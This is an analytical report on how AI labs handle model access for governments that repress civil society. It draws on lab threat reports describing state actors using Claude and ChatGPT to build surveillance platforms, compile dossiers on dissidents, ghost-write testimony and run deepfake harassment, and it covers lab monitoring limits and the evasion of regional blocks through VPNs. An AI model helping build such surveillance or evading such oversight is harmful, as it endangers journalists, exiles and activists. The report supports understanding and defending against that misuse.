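# AI model access for governments that have targeted civil society

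## What a lab decides when a government wants access

Some of the governments that want to buy the most capable AI models have spied on, jailed or smeared their critics. Frontier labs, the companies that train these models (such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), have to decide whether to serve these governments, on what terms, and when to stop. A lab's access policy is the set of rules it uses to make these decisions.

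The *Policy Brief on Government Interventions in AI* from the Global Network Initiative, a forum of technology companies, rights groups, investors and academics, lists five ways in which governments shape AI: binding law, non-binding guidance, investment, informal pressure, and purchasing and use. A government can therefore be a lab's customer and its regulator at the same time.

The decision is hard when the applicant is a state body, or a company working for one, and the state has a documented record of using surveillance, synthetic media or coercion against civil society. Civil society here means journalists, activists, dissidents, religious and minority groups, rights organisations and political opponents who act outside the state. The applicant may want the model for tax forms or vaccine records, but it may also want it for the police file on an opposition party, and the contract could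 have the same wording in both cases.

Sometimes a lab never receives an application for access. Anthropic (2026) reported that between January and July of that year it banned accounts that state-aligned actors, state contractors and spyware vendors had used to conduct surveillance with its Claude models. The company inferred who was probably behind the accounts from how they were used. The report is good evidence that such use happens, but the company chose which cases to publish, so they are not a reliable guide to how common it is.

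### Repression across borders

Many of the people at risk live abroad. Transnational repression is a government's effort to threaten, watch or silence people outside its borders. *How to Combat Transnational Repression* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, describes methods ranging from online harassment to killing. Two of the group's members write in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that the term comes from social science and has no legal definition yet. They argue that its core is the intent to silence dissent from abroad, which separates it from other state actions across borders. A state may cancel an exile's passport, pressure relatives at home, break into an email account or hire a private firm to do the work. Citizen Lab interviewed more than 80 people who believed their home states had targeted them digitally, and some had stopped writing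 or quit their advocacy.

Synthetic media is text, images, audio or video made by AI, including deepfakes (convincing fabrications of real people), cloned voices and invented personas. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) lists deepfakes, facial recognition and predictive policing among the tools that can extend a state's reach over its exiles. Harrison and Wisniak acknowledge that outsiders often cannot tell whether AI was used in a given operation, because technology companies disclose so little. Their examples include both documented and hypothetical cases.

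### Kinds of customer

Government agencies do very different kinds of work. A health ministry, for example, may want help with outbreak reports. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from Anthropic's lawsuit against the US government, describes a case involving the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency. In 2025 the CDC was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic then worked with its partners to allow uses that suited the agency's mission. Even a benign state customer may therefore ask a lab to loosen its safeguards, so the lab needs a basis for deciding which agencies' requests to grant.

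An interior ministry usually runs the police, and in many countries it also runs border control and the identity registers. It might ask for a tool that sorts emergency calls by urgency, and it could use much the same tool to sort posts about a demonstration. An intelligence agency might want a tool to translate intercepted messages, and it will seldom tell the seller whose messages they are.

Other buyers are state-adjacent. They are not government bodies, but a government owns or hires them, or they sell mainly to governments. A state-owned telephone operator may want a customer-service assistant for commercial reasons, but the government could later make other demands of the company. Some state-adjacent buyers are private surveillance vendors. Anthropic banned an account that it linked to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, which was building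 a profiling platform probably meant for customers in the Gulf. A lab that deals with such a vendor may never learn which governments buy the finished product.

The smallest customer in Anthropic's report was a lone consultant for Mali's security authorities, who used Claude to engineer a system for intercepting traffic on all of the country's mobile networks. Claude wrote software but never handled the intercepted material. This limits what a ban can achieve, because closing the account does not delete the code.

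### Routes to a model

How much a lab can notice depends on how the customer reaches the model. Anyone can open a consumer account, free or paid, on a website or phone. The prompts go to the lab's own servers, and according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps inputs and outputs on its consumer plans. With such records, a lab can reconstruct much of what a user did. Anthropic could report, for instance, that the user it linked to S2T fed Claude social media posts in batches of roughly 25 and asked for each author's location and political leanings. The lab can also close the account, but it can learn little from a login about who employs the user.

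A developer interface, or API, lets a customer's software send requests to the lab's servers. The lab can revoke this access too, but some business customers have zero data retention, meaning the lab does not store their prompts and answers. An automated filter can still check each request as it passes, but it cannot compare today's requests with last week's. Anthropic argues that larger patterns of misuse, including state-sponsored espionage, are visible only across many requests. From 9 June 2026 it therefore required that prompts and answers be kept for 30 days for its strongest models on every platform. Its staff may read this material only through a controlled procedure, for example after an automated flag, and a log records each access.

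Many regulated businesses found that hard to accept, and in September Anthropic announced an alternative. Under the plan in Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, eligible customers can keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Anthropic's automated systems still analyse the traffic, but the alerts go to the customer, and no Anthropic employee has to look at them. This suits a bank worried about stolen passwords, but if a security agency deliberately misused the model, the alerts would go to that same agency. Anthropic consulted public-sector customers as well as banks on the design, so its eligibility criteria matter a good deal where a government has a record of abuse.

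Customers can also rent a model from a cloud reseller such as Amazon Web Services (AWS), which offers models from several labs through its Bedrock service. The general rule in AWS's *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers* is that labs cannot enter the accounts where their models run and AWS does not pass them customers' prompts. There was a short-lived exception when Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. Bedrock customers had to let their traffic go to Anthropic for 30 days, according to InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026). Under the later terms in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, AWS stores Fable traffic for up to 30 days, may have its own staff review what a classifier flags, and shares none of it with Anthropic.

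The reseller also has finer control over access. AWS may suspend a single customer that breaks the terms or ignores its questions, whereas in June Anthropic asked AWS to revoke Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every user. Even on AWS, who sees a customer's data depends on the product. Anthropic handles the retained data itself when a customer buys through a separate product, Claude Platform on AWS.

A dedicated government deployment is a version or installation of a model that a lab sets aside for state users, sometimes on classified networks. The US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version named Claude Gov since March 2025. The software records a risk score for each prompt, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic cannot see the scores, has no direct view of how the department uses the model and has no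 technical means of enforcing its usage rules, which are purely contractual. Axios reported in *Anthropic* (2026) that the company had told an appeals court much the same, adding that it had no "kill switch". Anthropic had a motive to say so, because the department was accusing it of being a possible saboteur, but by August nobody in the district court case disputed the point.

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a very different arrangement with the same customer. OpenAI says the models run only in the cloud, the company operates and updates the classifiers that check their use, staff with security clearances stay involved, and the company may terminate the contract if the department breaks it. OpenAI published this account to defend a contested deal. If it is accurate, the two deployments differ in engineering and staffing, both of which a lab can settle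 before it signs.

In an on-premises deployment, the model runs on the customer's own computers, and the developer may have no view of how it is used. The developer can withhold updates and end the licence, but the installed copy keeps working unless the developer has built in a technical lock. OpenAI refused a related arrangement, deployment on "edge devices" (hardware at the point of use, such as a drone), partly because its own checks depend on the cloud.

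Anyone can download an open-weight model's trained parameters and run them, so the lab that released it cannot choose its users, cut them off, or see their prompts. OpenAI's gpt-oss models are open-weight. Customers can also rent them through Amazon Bedrock, where AWS retains flagged traffic from OpenAI's other models but exempts gpt-oss.

### The four decisions

An access policy contains four separate decisions. The first is admission, or whether to take the customer at all. A lab can decide this by geography, with a supported-regions policy that lists the countries where people may use its services. It can also look at the individual buyer through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which are used to establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product.

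The state makes part of the admission decision through export controls, which are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or technology go to certain destinations, users or uses. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reported that in June the US Commerce Department used these controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including foreigners inside the United States and the company's own non-citizen staff. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone, which was the reason for its request to AWS. Fable 5 has since returned.

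The lab then decides which uses to permit and sets them out in a usage policy. The terms can differ between customers. Anthropic gave the Department of War looser terms than it gave commercial customers, but kept two prohibitions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare.

A lab monitors customers to find out whether they keep to the terms. If a customer does not, the lab can withdraw access, with measures ranging from refusing a request to closing an account or ending a contract. Decisions about monitoring and withdrawal depend heavily on how the customer gets access to the model. A lab that sells a model for on-premises use has largely made both decisions at the time of sale, regardless of its usage policy.

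Claude Gov shows that a lab can have some of the four without the others. Anthropic accepted the customer and wrote down the permitted uses, but it could not monitor those uses and had no technical means of withdrawing access. The dispute that followed was only about permitted uses. The Department of War demanded the right to "all lawful uses", Anthropic refused to drop its last two prohibitions, and in February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's products. The district court ruled in August that the government had retaliated unlawfully. In September a federal appeals court upheld a separate designation of Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, made under a different statute, and the company has asked for a rehearing, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

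Human rights due diligence applies to all four decisions. It is the process by which a company finds, prevents and accounts for harm to people's rights linked to its business. It continues for as long as the customer uses the product, whereas know-your-customer (KYC) checks can end when the customer signs.

### Four views and what divides them

One view is that a lab should refuse certain states and the companies they control, whatever the stated purpose. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, though the reason it cited was America's lead in AI. A second view is that the lab should judge each customer and each use, so a health ministry might get access that the same state's interior ministry does not. A third, which underlies OpenAI's agreement with the Department of War, is that labs should serve partner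 governments under conditions the labs can check and enforce. Others would leave the decision to export-control authorities, arguing that governments rather than companies should choose which foreign states receive a strategic technology.

The disagreement is partly about facts. If a government that one lab refuses can buy from another, or download an adequate open-weight model, the lab loses a sale and does little to protect dissidents. If the substitutes are clearly worse, refusal may protect people. Judging each customer and use requires the lab to know who the customer is and see what it does with the model, which is realistic for only some access routes. Setting conditions on a partner government also requires the lab to be willing to give up a large contract.

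A lab has to decide how serious and how recent a government's abuses must be to count as a record of targeting civil society, and whether to apply the same test to its own government and that government's allies as to adversaries. If it finds abuse, it also has to decide what it owes the customer it suspects and the people that customer was watching.

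## How states have used AI models against critics

Most of the evidence that governments have used frontier models against their critics comes from AI labs. Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports that describe accounts they have banned and say who they think was using them. Their investigators can read prompts, trace connections between accounts and look for the output on the open internet. They often rate their confidence in an attribution as low, medium or high. The fullest of these reports, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Outside investigators have documented a few more cases, mainly of deepfakes.

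### Watching a whole population

A consultant in Mali was building a platform called Lakana 360 for the country's intelligence service, the Agence Nationale de la Sécurité d'État. According to Anthropic, the platform monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards across Mali's three mobile operators. Its lowest layer collects call records, text messages and voice calls. Other parts recognise people by voice when they switch SIM cards, flag anyone who uses encryption, infer secret meetings and match phone users against the national biometric register.

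Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. One component of Lakana 360 uses a language model to write an intelligence file on the owner of any phone number, and the consultant removed its warrant check. By default, an officer can order a file without showing legal authority, and the system keeps the data indefinitely. Removing the check is strong evidence of intent, because the check's only function was to restrain the agency.

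The US State Department and others had already documented that Mali's security services detained and abducted opposition figures, journalists and activists. Anthropic does not identify anyone the agency has tracked with the platform. It could hardly have learned who was tracked from Claude, because the finished system runs on local computers with other language models. For the same reason, the system kept working after the ban.

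Two Iranian units used 16 Claude accounts to extend a central case-management system called Arman. A person's file in Arman holds their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab for "action". One unit, with seven departments and offices across Iran's provinces, claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year. It gave Claude the system's source code and had it build a web interface. The unit also had Claude analyse 155,216 tweets, and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts to monitor.

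The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to write tools to identify people. One tool linked phone numbers to identities, and another was a fake web page for stealing national ID details. The unit's main product was a Firefox extension that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected users' identities from social networks. A member of the unit put the extension to use.

Anthropic has high confidence that both units were associated with Iran's paramilitary domestic security forces, and it found evidence that they responded to orders from senior officials. The figure of 6,388 is less reliable because it comes from the unit itself, which had reason to overstate its activity.

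The user of another Iranian account designed parts of a surveillance system that combined number-plate recognition with the interception of phone identifiers. Another built web pages about tools for getting around censorship, and the pages served malware only to visitors inside Iran. Anthropic does not name an agency behind the malware.

S2T was still piloting its platform for customers in the Gulf when Anthropic caught the project. The platform sorted social media users into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural), recorded where members of the diaspora were and whether they supported the government, and produced briefings in formal Arabic with suggested counter-narratives. Anthropic found no evidence that S2T had used the later steps, such as phishing, on real people. The outside evidence for this case is unusually good. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden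 Stories found an S2T brochure in leaked files from the Colombian military, and the product it advertised closely matches what Anthropic saw.

### Files on individual critics

The Chinese cases involve a lot of paperwork. Anthropic banned three groups of users who worked on "stability maintenance", the Chinese party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. One group, which Anthropic believes was a municipal cyber police unit, automated a daily report on politically sensitive incidents. The group's software queried a government surveillance database and followed a prominent dissident's account overseas.

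A police academy student had Claude write guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". The measures included stopping people before they could file petitions, summoning them for coercive interviews and monitoring their movements and messages. A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. The bureau wrote a manual on its method for the rest of the office, including a prompt instructing Claude to act as an intelligence analyst serving the state.

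The bureau also asked for the gathering point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues for Uyghur cultural events in Turkey. This information would be useful to someone on the ground. Anthropic considers these requests the most serious part of the case, but it does not report whether anyone acted on the answers.

Another group of accounts compiled dossiers on religious figures across Asia. The targets included Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile and followers of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China labels an "evil cult". A standard form had fields for each person's China-related activities, scandals and *zhuāshǒu* ("grab handles"), or points of leverage. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and the floor plans of religious buildings.

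Anthropic says that a single office was producing thousands of investigations a month, work that had once occupied many teams of analysts. The company believes the operation was aligned with the Chinese government. One user told Claude that they were an information security officer for the state.

Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran a system that turned 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day into restricted briefings for officials. The system used Claude to score each item for political sensitivity and to put scare quotes around phrases such as "human rights violations". Some of the briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out.

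Some users have asked for help planning surveillance tools. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a user, probably connected to a Chinese government body, who asked ChatGPT to help write a proposal for a "High-Risk Uyghur-Related Inflow Warning Model". The system would compare transport bookings with police records to give early warning of travel by people in the "high-risk Uyghur-related" category, which the proposal did not define. Another user, supposedly working for a government client, asked for project plans for a "probe" that would scan X, Facebook, YouTube and other platforms for ethnic, religious and political content. Neither user asked ChatGPT to do the monitoring, and OpenAI could not confirm that any agency had used such a tool.

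The same investigation found users researching particular critics. One asked who funded an X account that criticised the Chinese government, and another asked who had organised a petition in Mongolia. ChatGPT returned only public information, which answered neither question.

### Reaching critics abroad

The most developed surveillance operation that Anthropic found was an attempt to recruit informants in Syria. The operator, who worked in Chinese and knew no Arabic, was looking for people who might have access to Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. China designates these units as terrorist and wanted information about them.

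The operator first used other software to extract messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned the messages into structured profiles in Chinese and helped identify people who were short of money, separated from their families or disillusioned. The operator noted which of them still had relatives in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region, where China's domestic security services could pressure those relatives. Claude then drafted messages to the targets in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. It also acted as an Arabic-speaking consultant, checking the messages for mistakes that might expose the operator. The operator offered some of the targets money for reports on the Uyghur units.

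This operator was watching Uyghur journalists in the diaspora as well as armed groups, and planned to use bots and mass complaints to platforms against those who worked for the *Uyghur Post*. A government might more easily defend the spying on armed groups as ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic thinks, with low confidence, that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not an officer.

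OpenAI learned of a much larger Chinese programme from a single ChatGPT account. Its *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) links the account to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement, who asked the model to polish status reports on "cyber special operations". The user's material referred to more than 100 tactics for identifying, pressuring and silencing critics. One report mentioned 300 operators in the user's province, and others mentioned equivalent teams elsewhere in China.

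Some tactics were direct intimidation. According to the user, operators posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident, apparently living in the United States, that the dissident's public statements had broken the law. They also spread a fake obituary of the dissident Jie Lijian, with photographs of a gravestone.

Other tactics exploited the rules of social media platforms. Operators forged documents from a US county court and sent them to a platform, hoping for a takedown, but did not complete the attempt. They also provoked Hui Bo, a critic on X, into arguments and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies.

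All of this comes from drafts the user was preparing for official reports. OpenAI could check parts of it. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported the false obituaries in 2023, X had restricted Hui's account, and a search for his name brought up several impostors with his profile picture. OpenAI could not confirm the story about the immigration officials.

ChatGPT played a small part in the programme. It edited reports but refused to plan a smear campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. The campaign apparently went ahead without it, and the posts that OpenAI found online did not appear to come from its models. The user's reports mentioned tests of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5. The case is much better evidence of how Chinese police want to use AI than of what access to ChatGPT gave them.

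Private companies do similar work for provincial governments. The first group of users in OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) probably belonged to a social media team at a Chinese technology firm. Much of their output attacked American data centres, but they also asked for insults against Li Ying, a dissident better known as Teacher Li. The "cyber special operations" user had also described attacks on Li, and Anthropic found that the users in its "stability maintenance" case were monitoring his X account. Two companies found the same target through different accounts, which makes the general picture more credible.

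A second group used terms typical of China's public security system and asked ChatGPT to outline a tool that would automatically collect posts by "key persons". The model gave general advice on data storage. OpenAI could not determine which institution these users worked for.

### Front organisations and ghost-written testimony

A government can use a model to speak in civil society's name, as in an operation that Anthropic attributes with high confidence to United Arab Emirates (UAE) officials. A standing instruction file gave Claude the mission of dismantling the Muslim Brotherhood worldwide across hundreds of sessions. The operator ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and created a front NGO that copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation and published human rights reports written for the state.

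The operator also wrote full testimony for two people to deliver at the 62nd session of the UN Human Rights Council, using the identity of a real Sudanese rights group and making sure neither speech mentioned the UAE. According to Anthropic, the aim was to pass off material that served a party to Sudan's conflict as testimony from independent local witnesses. Other files profiled 18 members of the European Parliament, several prominent journalists and the UN special rapporteurs (independent experts who investigate for the council) who had criticised Emirati conduct in Sudan.

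Anthropic is inconsistent about whether the speeches took place. In its list of trends, it refers to testimony "delivered in a live UN Human Rights Council session", but in its detailed account it says it cannot confirm that the testimony reached its audience. The cautious version is safer to rely on. Even an unsuccessful attempt could do damage, because discovering planted witnesses makes it easier to dismiss real ones.

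Anthropic also banned three accounts whose users worked in or for Iranian state propaganda institutions. The users rewrote the security services' public bulletins as posts by seemingly independent people, attacked the persecuted Bahá'í religious minority, and kept databases that named opposition figures.

In the Central African Republic, a Russian speaker used Claude to run propaganda through a local radio station and update records on opposition politicians. Anthropic linked this person to the influence branch of the Wagner mercenary group, which it says probably came under Russian foreign intelligence in 2023. The operator forged documents from the country's gendarmerie and defence ministry. The operator also asked Claude to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them, but Claude refused.

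### Synthetic media

Much of the synthetic media in the labs' reports is text. Anthropic says that someone working in the same place as one of the Iranian surveillance units cloned the voices of three Iranian writers and prepared material in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession. "Voice" here probably means writing style, not speech, because this person used Claude's custom skills, which are reusable sets of instructions.

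In another case, Claude read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then copied his style in live political conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know they were talking to a machine. The operators also built profiles of people inside Iran that included their arrest histories. Anthropic traced this operation to the People's Mojahedin, an exiled Iranian opposition group, so both a government and an opposition group have used such methods on Iranian dissidents.

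Fake people are easier to create than imitations of real ones. S2T's developer had more than 255 synthetic accounts, some written as supporters of the Iranian government and others as opponents. Forbidden Stories had earlier described how S2T's product used fake accounts to enter private chat groups, collect member lists and send members phishing links. Convincing posts would make such accounts easier to trust, but Anthropic could not confirm that S2T had achieved this.

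The Chinese contractors in OpenAI's June 2026 investigation posed as Chinese immigrants, students and mothers living in the United States. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian operation that used invented journalists and a Russian one that ran a fake research centre. Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the centre recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

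The better evidence on deepfakes of exiles comes from outside the labs. Claude had no image generator during the period Anthropic covered. The outside investigators do not identify which company's model made the images, so their cases show how states and their supporters use synthetic media but not which lab could have prevented it.

The strongest case is in RRM Canada's *Canada targeted in a new Chinese transnational repression campaign linked to ‘Spamouflage’*. RRM Canada, a government unit that tracks foreign information manipulation, found a campaign against ten Mandarin-speaking people in Canada that began on 31 August 2024. Deepfake videos showed one of them, an online commentator, accusing Canadian politicians of corruption and sexual scandals. Fake accounts posted links to the videos under posts by government departments, Canadian media and politicians. RRM Canada believes the operators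 wanted, in part, to provoke the authorities into investigating him.

The campaign used a website to publish private information about the other nine people, including home addresses and phone numbers. Dozens of bot-like accounts also posted sexually explicit deepfake photos of one of the nine, the network's first known use of this tactic against someone in Canada. The Bureau's *She Exposed Beijing’s Secret Police* identifies Yao Zhang, a Quebec accountant turned influencer, as a target of such images and says the attacks came after she travelled to Taiwan in January 2024. RRM Canada also cites a Radio Free Asia report that the network had used sexually explicit imagery against an Australian journalist.

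*Rapid Response Mechanism Canada detects second ‘Spamouflage’ campaign targeting Canada-based Chinese-language commentators* (Global Affairs Canada, March 2025) publicly attributed the campaign to China. RRM Canada, the unit that detected it, has high confidence in that attribution. The unit recognised the campaign as the work of Spamouflage, a long-running network of fake accounts, partly because bots from earlier campaigns reappeared. In 2023, Meta had linked the network to individuals associated with Chinese law enforcement.

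The Canadian finding is not completely independent of the technology companies, since the unit relied on their research to recognise the network. The unit also notes that OpenAI had tied the website to Spamouflage in May 2024. OpenAI says the same about a site that its "cyber special operations" user described, so the two are probably the same website. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, provides some separate support. *CCP using information operations to harass Canadian politicians*, published in The Strategist, reports the institute's own analysis of deepfakes in which Liu Xin, a political video blogger in Canada, appeared to make similar accusations. The institute judged that the accounts were highly likely to be part of Spamouflage.

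Who made the images, and whether they used AI, is much less certain in a case in Britain and Australia. Human Rights Watch's *Sexual Harassment of Chinese Critics Abroad* (2025) describes sexually explicit deepfakes of the exiled Hong Kong activists Carmen Lau and Ted Hui and of their families. At least half a dozen of Lau's former neighbours in Maidenhead, England, received letters from Macau that portrayed her as a sex worker, according to the Guardian's account in the AI Incident Database. Police in both countries failed to trace the source of the images. It is unclear whether anyone used AI, since Lau told the BBC, in a report carried by MyJoyOnline, that the pictures were "AI-generated or photo-shopped".

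Human Rights Watch argues that Beijing encourages such harassment by issuing arrest warrants and bounties for exiles, but it does not claim that the Chinese government sent the letters. It also cites a 2024 case in which investigators traced sexually suggestive posts about a 16-year-old girl to China's security agencies. Her father, Deng Yuwen, is a critic living in the United States.

In *How AI is Powering Transnational Repression*, Harrison and Wisniak (2026) write that China reportedly used a deepfake video in 2025 to discredit Rushan Abbas, who runs a Uyghur rights group in the United States. They do not explain how anyone established who made the video. They also argue that such campaigns disproportionately target women. The sexual content of the Canadian and British cases fits that claim, but so few cases cannot show that it is true in general.

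### Ordinary accounts, not government contracts

In the labs' cases described here, no lab knowingly sold access to the government responsible. The Malian consultant was an ordinary subscriber. The Iranian propagandists got around Anthropic's block on their country with foreign phone numbers and virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide where a user is connecting from. OpenAI's Chinese users also relied on VPNs. A rule about which governments may sign a contract would not have stopped any of these people, so labs can learn more from these cases about detecting misuse than about choosing customers.

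They also do not show that governments with contracts behave better. If an agency misused a dedicated government deployment or an on-premises model, the lab might not see the misuse and so could not report it.

Many of the users in these cases were contractors or vendors. One Turkish company, BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform and fabricated dossiers on a Malaysian opposition politician and civil society groups. It then sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, though Anthropic found no evidence that it won one. A lab that examined only government bodies would miss such companies.

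Most of what the models did was routine office work or programming. OpenAI concluded in 2025 that ChatGPT's research had been convenient for one Chinese influence operation but had not necessarily given it any new capability. That is probably true of many of these cases, but an office that can use a model to produce thousands of investigations a month can keep files on people it would once have ignored. In the Syrian case, the operator did gain a new ability, because Claude supplied Arabic that would otherwise have required a specialist.

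### The labs' reports as evidence

Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical of misuse. OpenAI calls its 2025 findings on China a "limited snapshot" of use by individuals. Readers do not know how many suspicious accounts the investigators examined or which cases they left out, so the reports cannot show which governments are the worst offenders.

Careless users are also easier to catch. The Iranian propagandists repeatedly mentioned their locations, institutions and job titles in conversations with Claude, and some of their documents had official branding. An agency whose staff didn't mention their employer could have done the same work and been less likely to appear in a report. The reports also leave out teams that use only open-weight models.

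The labs that report these cases have their own interests. OpenAI presents its investigations as part of a campaign for "democratic AI", and its 2025 chapter on authoritarian abuse used China as its only example. Its June 2026 report was partly about a smear campaign against OpenAI itself. These interests are a reason to doubt whether the labs' selection of cases is balanced, more than to doubt the individual findings. Anthropic has published cases involving the UAE, which is a US partner, and S2T, a vendor with apparent Israeli links.

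Outsiders cannot read the original prompts, so the most reliable cases are those where independent evidence matches the lab's account. S2T's leaked brochure is one example of such evidence. In the Central African case, the investigative group All Eyes on Wagner gave Anthropic its first tip and independently confirmed who was involved. Anthropic cites no comparable confirmation for its accounts of Lakana 360 and Arman, which are detailed and plausible but for now depend on its word.

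### What happened to the people targeted

The labs know little about the consequences for the people targeted. Anthropic does not report whether Chinese police detained any of the ten citizens whom the police student named, or whether anyone in Syria took the money. It also cannot track an influence operation through activity on Claude once the operation goes live. In OpenAI's case, the law-enforcement user wrote that harassment had led some dissidents to post less or give up entirely. OpenAI takes these claims seriously but cannot prove them, and an official describing a programme to superiors has a motive to exaggerate.

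Both labs rate influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from one to six according to how far the content spreads. Most of the operations described here scored three or lower, which suggests they had little effect on public opinion. But the scale is a poor measure of harassment, which can work without a large audience. In the Canadian campaign, nearly all the posts on X had 30 views or fewer, according to RRM Canada, but the operators had also published one target's passport number and home phone number. The people who harassed Lau needed only a few of her neighbours to open their mail.

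Victims' accounts could fill some of the gaps, but Harrison and Wisniak point out that people in targeted communities often face serious risks when they report what happened to them.

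## Refusing customers by country and ownership

The simplest access policy is to refuse every customer in certain countries, along with any company that people in those countries control. The first argument for it is that some governments can order a company to hand over data or help the security services, and the company cannot realistically refuse. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires organisations and citizens to support intelligence work and to keep what they learn about it secret. A Chinese company may sincerely promise a lab that it will never pass a model's output to the police, but it cannot guarantee this. If it had to break the promise, the same law might stop it from telling the lab.

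The lab can seldom check such a promise. Even if it sees the customer's prompts, it cannot track how the output is used in the customer's other systems. A lab that judges customers one by one therefore relies heavily on what they say about themselves, and a customer working for a security agency has the most reason to lie. Ownership can also be hard to verify, but it leaves records that the customer did not write for the lab.

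Case-by-case review also usually favors the sale, because a lab knows what a contract is worth, whereas the harm to a dissident is uncertain and may never come to light. A published rule takes the decision away from the people who want the sale, and outsiders can complain if the lab breaks it. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* let the company drop any business customer on 30 days' notice without giving a reason, so the effect of its rule is to make it harder for Anthropic to accept the customers the rule covers.

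### Anthropic's ownership rule

Anthropic's terms had long prohibited the use of Claude in certain regions, but companies from those regions kept getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (September 2025) set out a rule meant to close this loophole.

Anthropic treats anywhere not on its list of supported countries as an unsupported region. It refuses any customer that is more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in unsupported regions, wherever the customer operates. It therefore refuses a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore or Dublin, just as it refuses the head office in China. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority-controlled by China, Russia, Iran, and North Korea*, the rule also covers organisations that use Claude through a cloud service.

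Anthropic's main argument was that companies controlled by authoritarian states find it hard to resist those states' legal demands, wherever they operate and whatever their staff would prefer. It feared that such companies would use Claude to build applications for hostile military and intelligence services. It also feared distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, and competition from the companies that did it. The announcement refers to "broader authoritarian objectives" but does not mention dissidents, journalists or exiles.

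Anthropic expected to lose revenue in "the low hundreds of millions of dollars", according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025). The Decoder called the rule the first of its kind from a major US AI company and reported that an Anthropic executive expected some of the business to go to competitors.

The current version took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that it excludes any organisation incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, and any organisation majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. This is broader than the 50% test of 2025, which mentioned only corporate owners. The rule now clearly covers a Cypriot company that a Russian businessman personally holds a majority stake in, and a company that someone in an unsupported region controls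 with less than half of its shares.

Anthropic calls the new text of its access rules a clarification, and the Russian press overstated how much had changed. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) compared the lists of supported countries from May and November and found them identical. According to Meduza, employees of a company registered in an unsupported region cannot use Claude even if they work in a supported one. The Russian business daily Kommersant reports in *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026) that the restrictions cover the chatbot, the coding tool, the API and access through resellers. It adds that Anthropic wanted to remove revenue from rule-breaking customers before its stock-market listing, a motive that neither Meduza nor EconoTimes reports.

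The rule binds customers by contract because Anthropic's commercial terms include the supported-regions policy. Customers must help the company verify who they are and how they use Claude, and Anthropic may suspend them if it reasonably believes they are breaching the terms. A separate clause forbids access that US export or sanctions law prohibits, so the ownership rule goes beyond what the law requires of the company.

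Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) focuses on how customers use its products and does not exclude any industry as such. Customers must also satisfy Anthropic's country and ownership rules, so a Chinese-owned hospital group in Malaysia could not get access by showing that it only wanted to summarise patient notes.

### Counting indirect ownership

The phrase "directly or indirectly" leaves open how to calculate ownership through a chain of companies. For example, a parent company in an unsupported region might own 70% of a holding company headquartered in a supported country, which in turn owns 60% of a firm in Singapore. If the holding company were also headquartered in an unsupported region, its 60% stake alone would decide the case.

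One method is to multiply the stakes:

0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42

The parent has a 42% economic interest in the Singapore firm. If the firm paid out $100 in dividends and the holding company passed on its share, the parent would receive $42. By this method, the parent's interest is below the threshold, so Anthropic could serve the firm.

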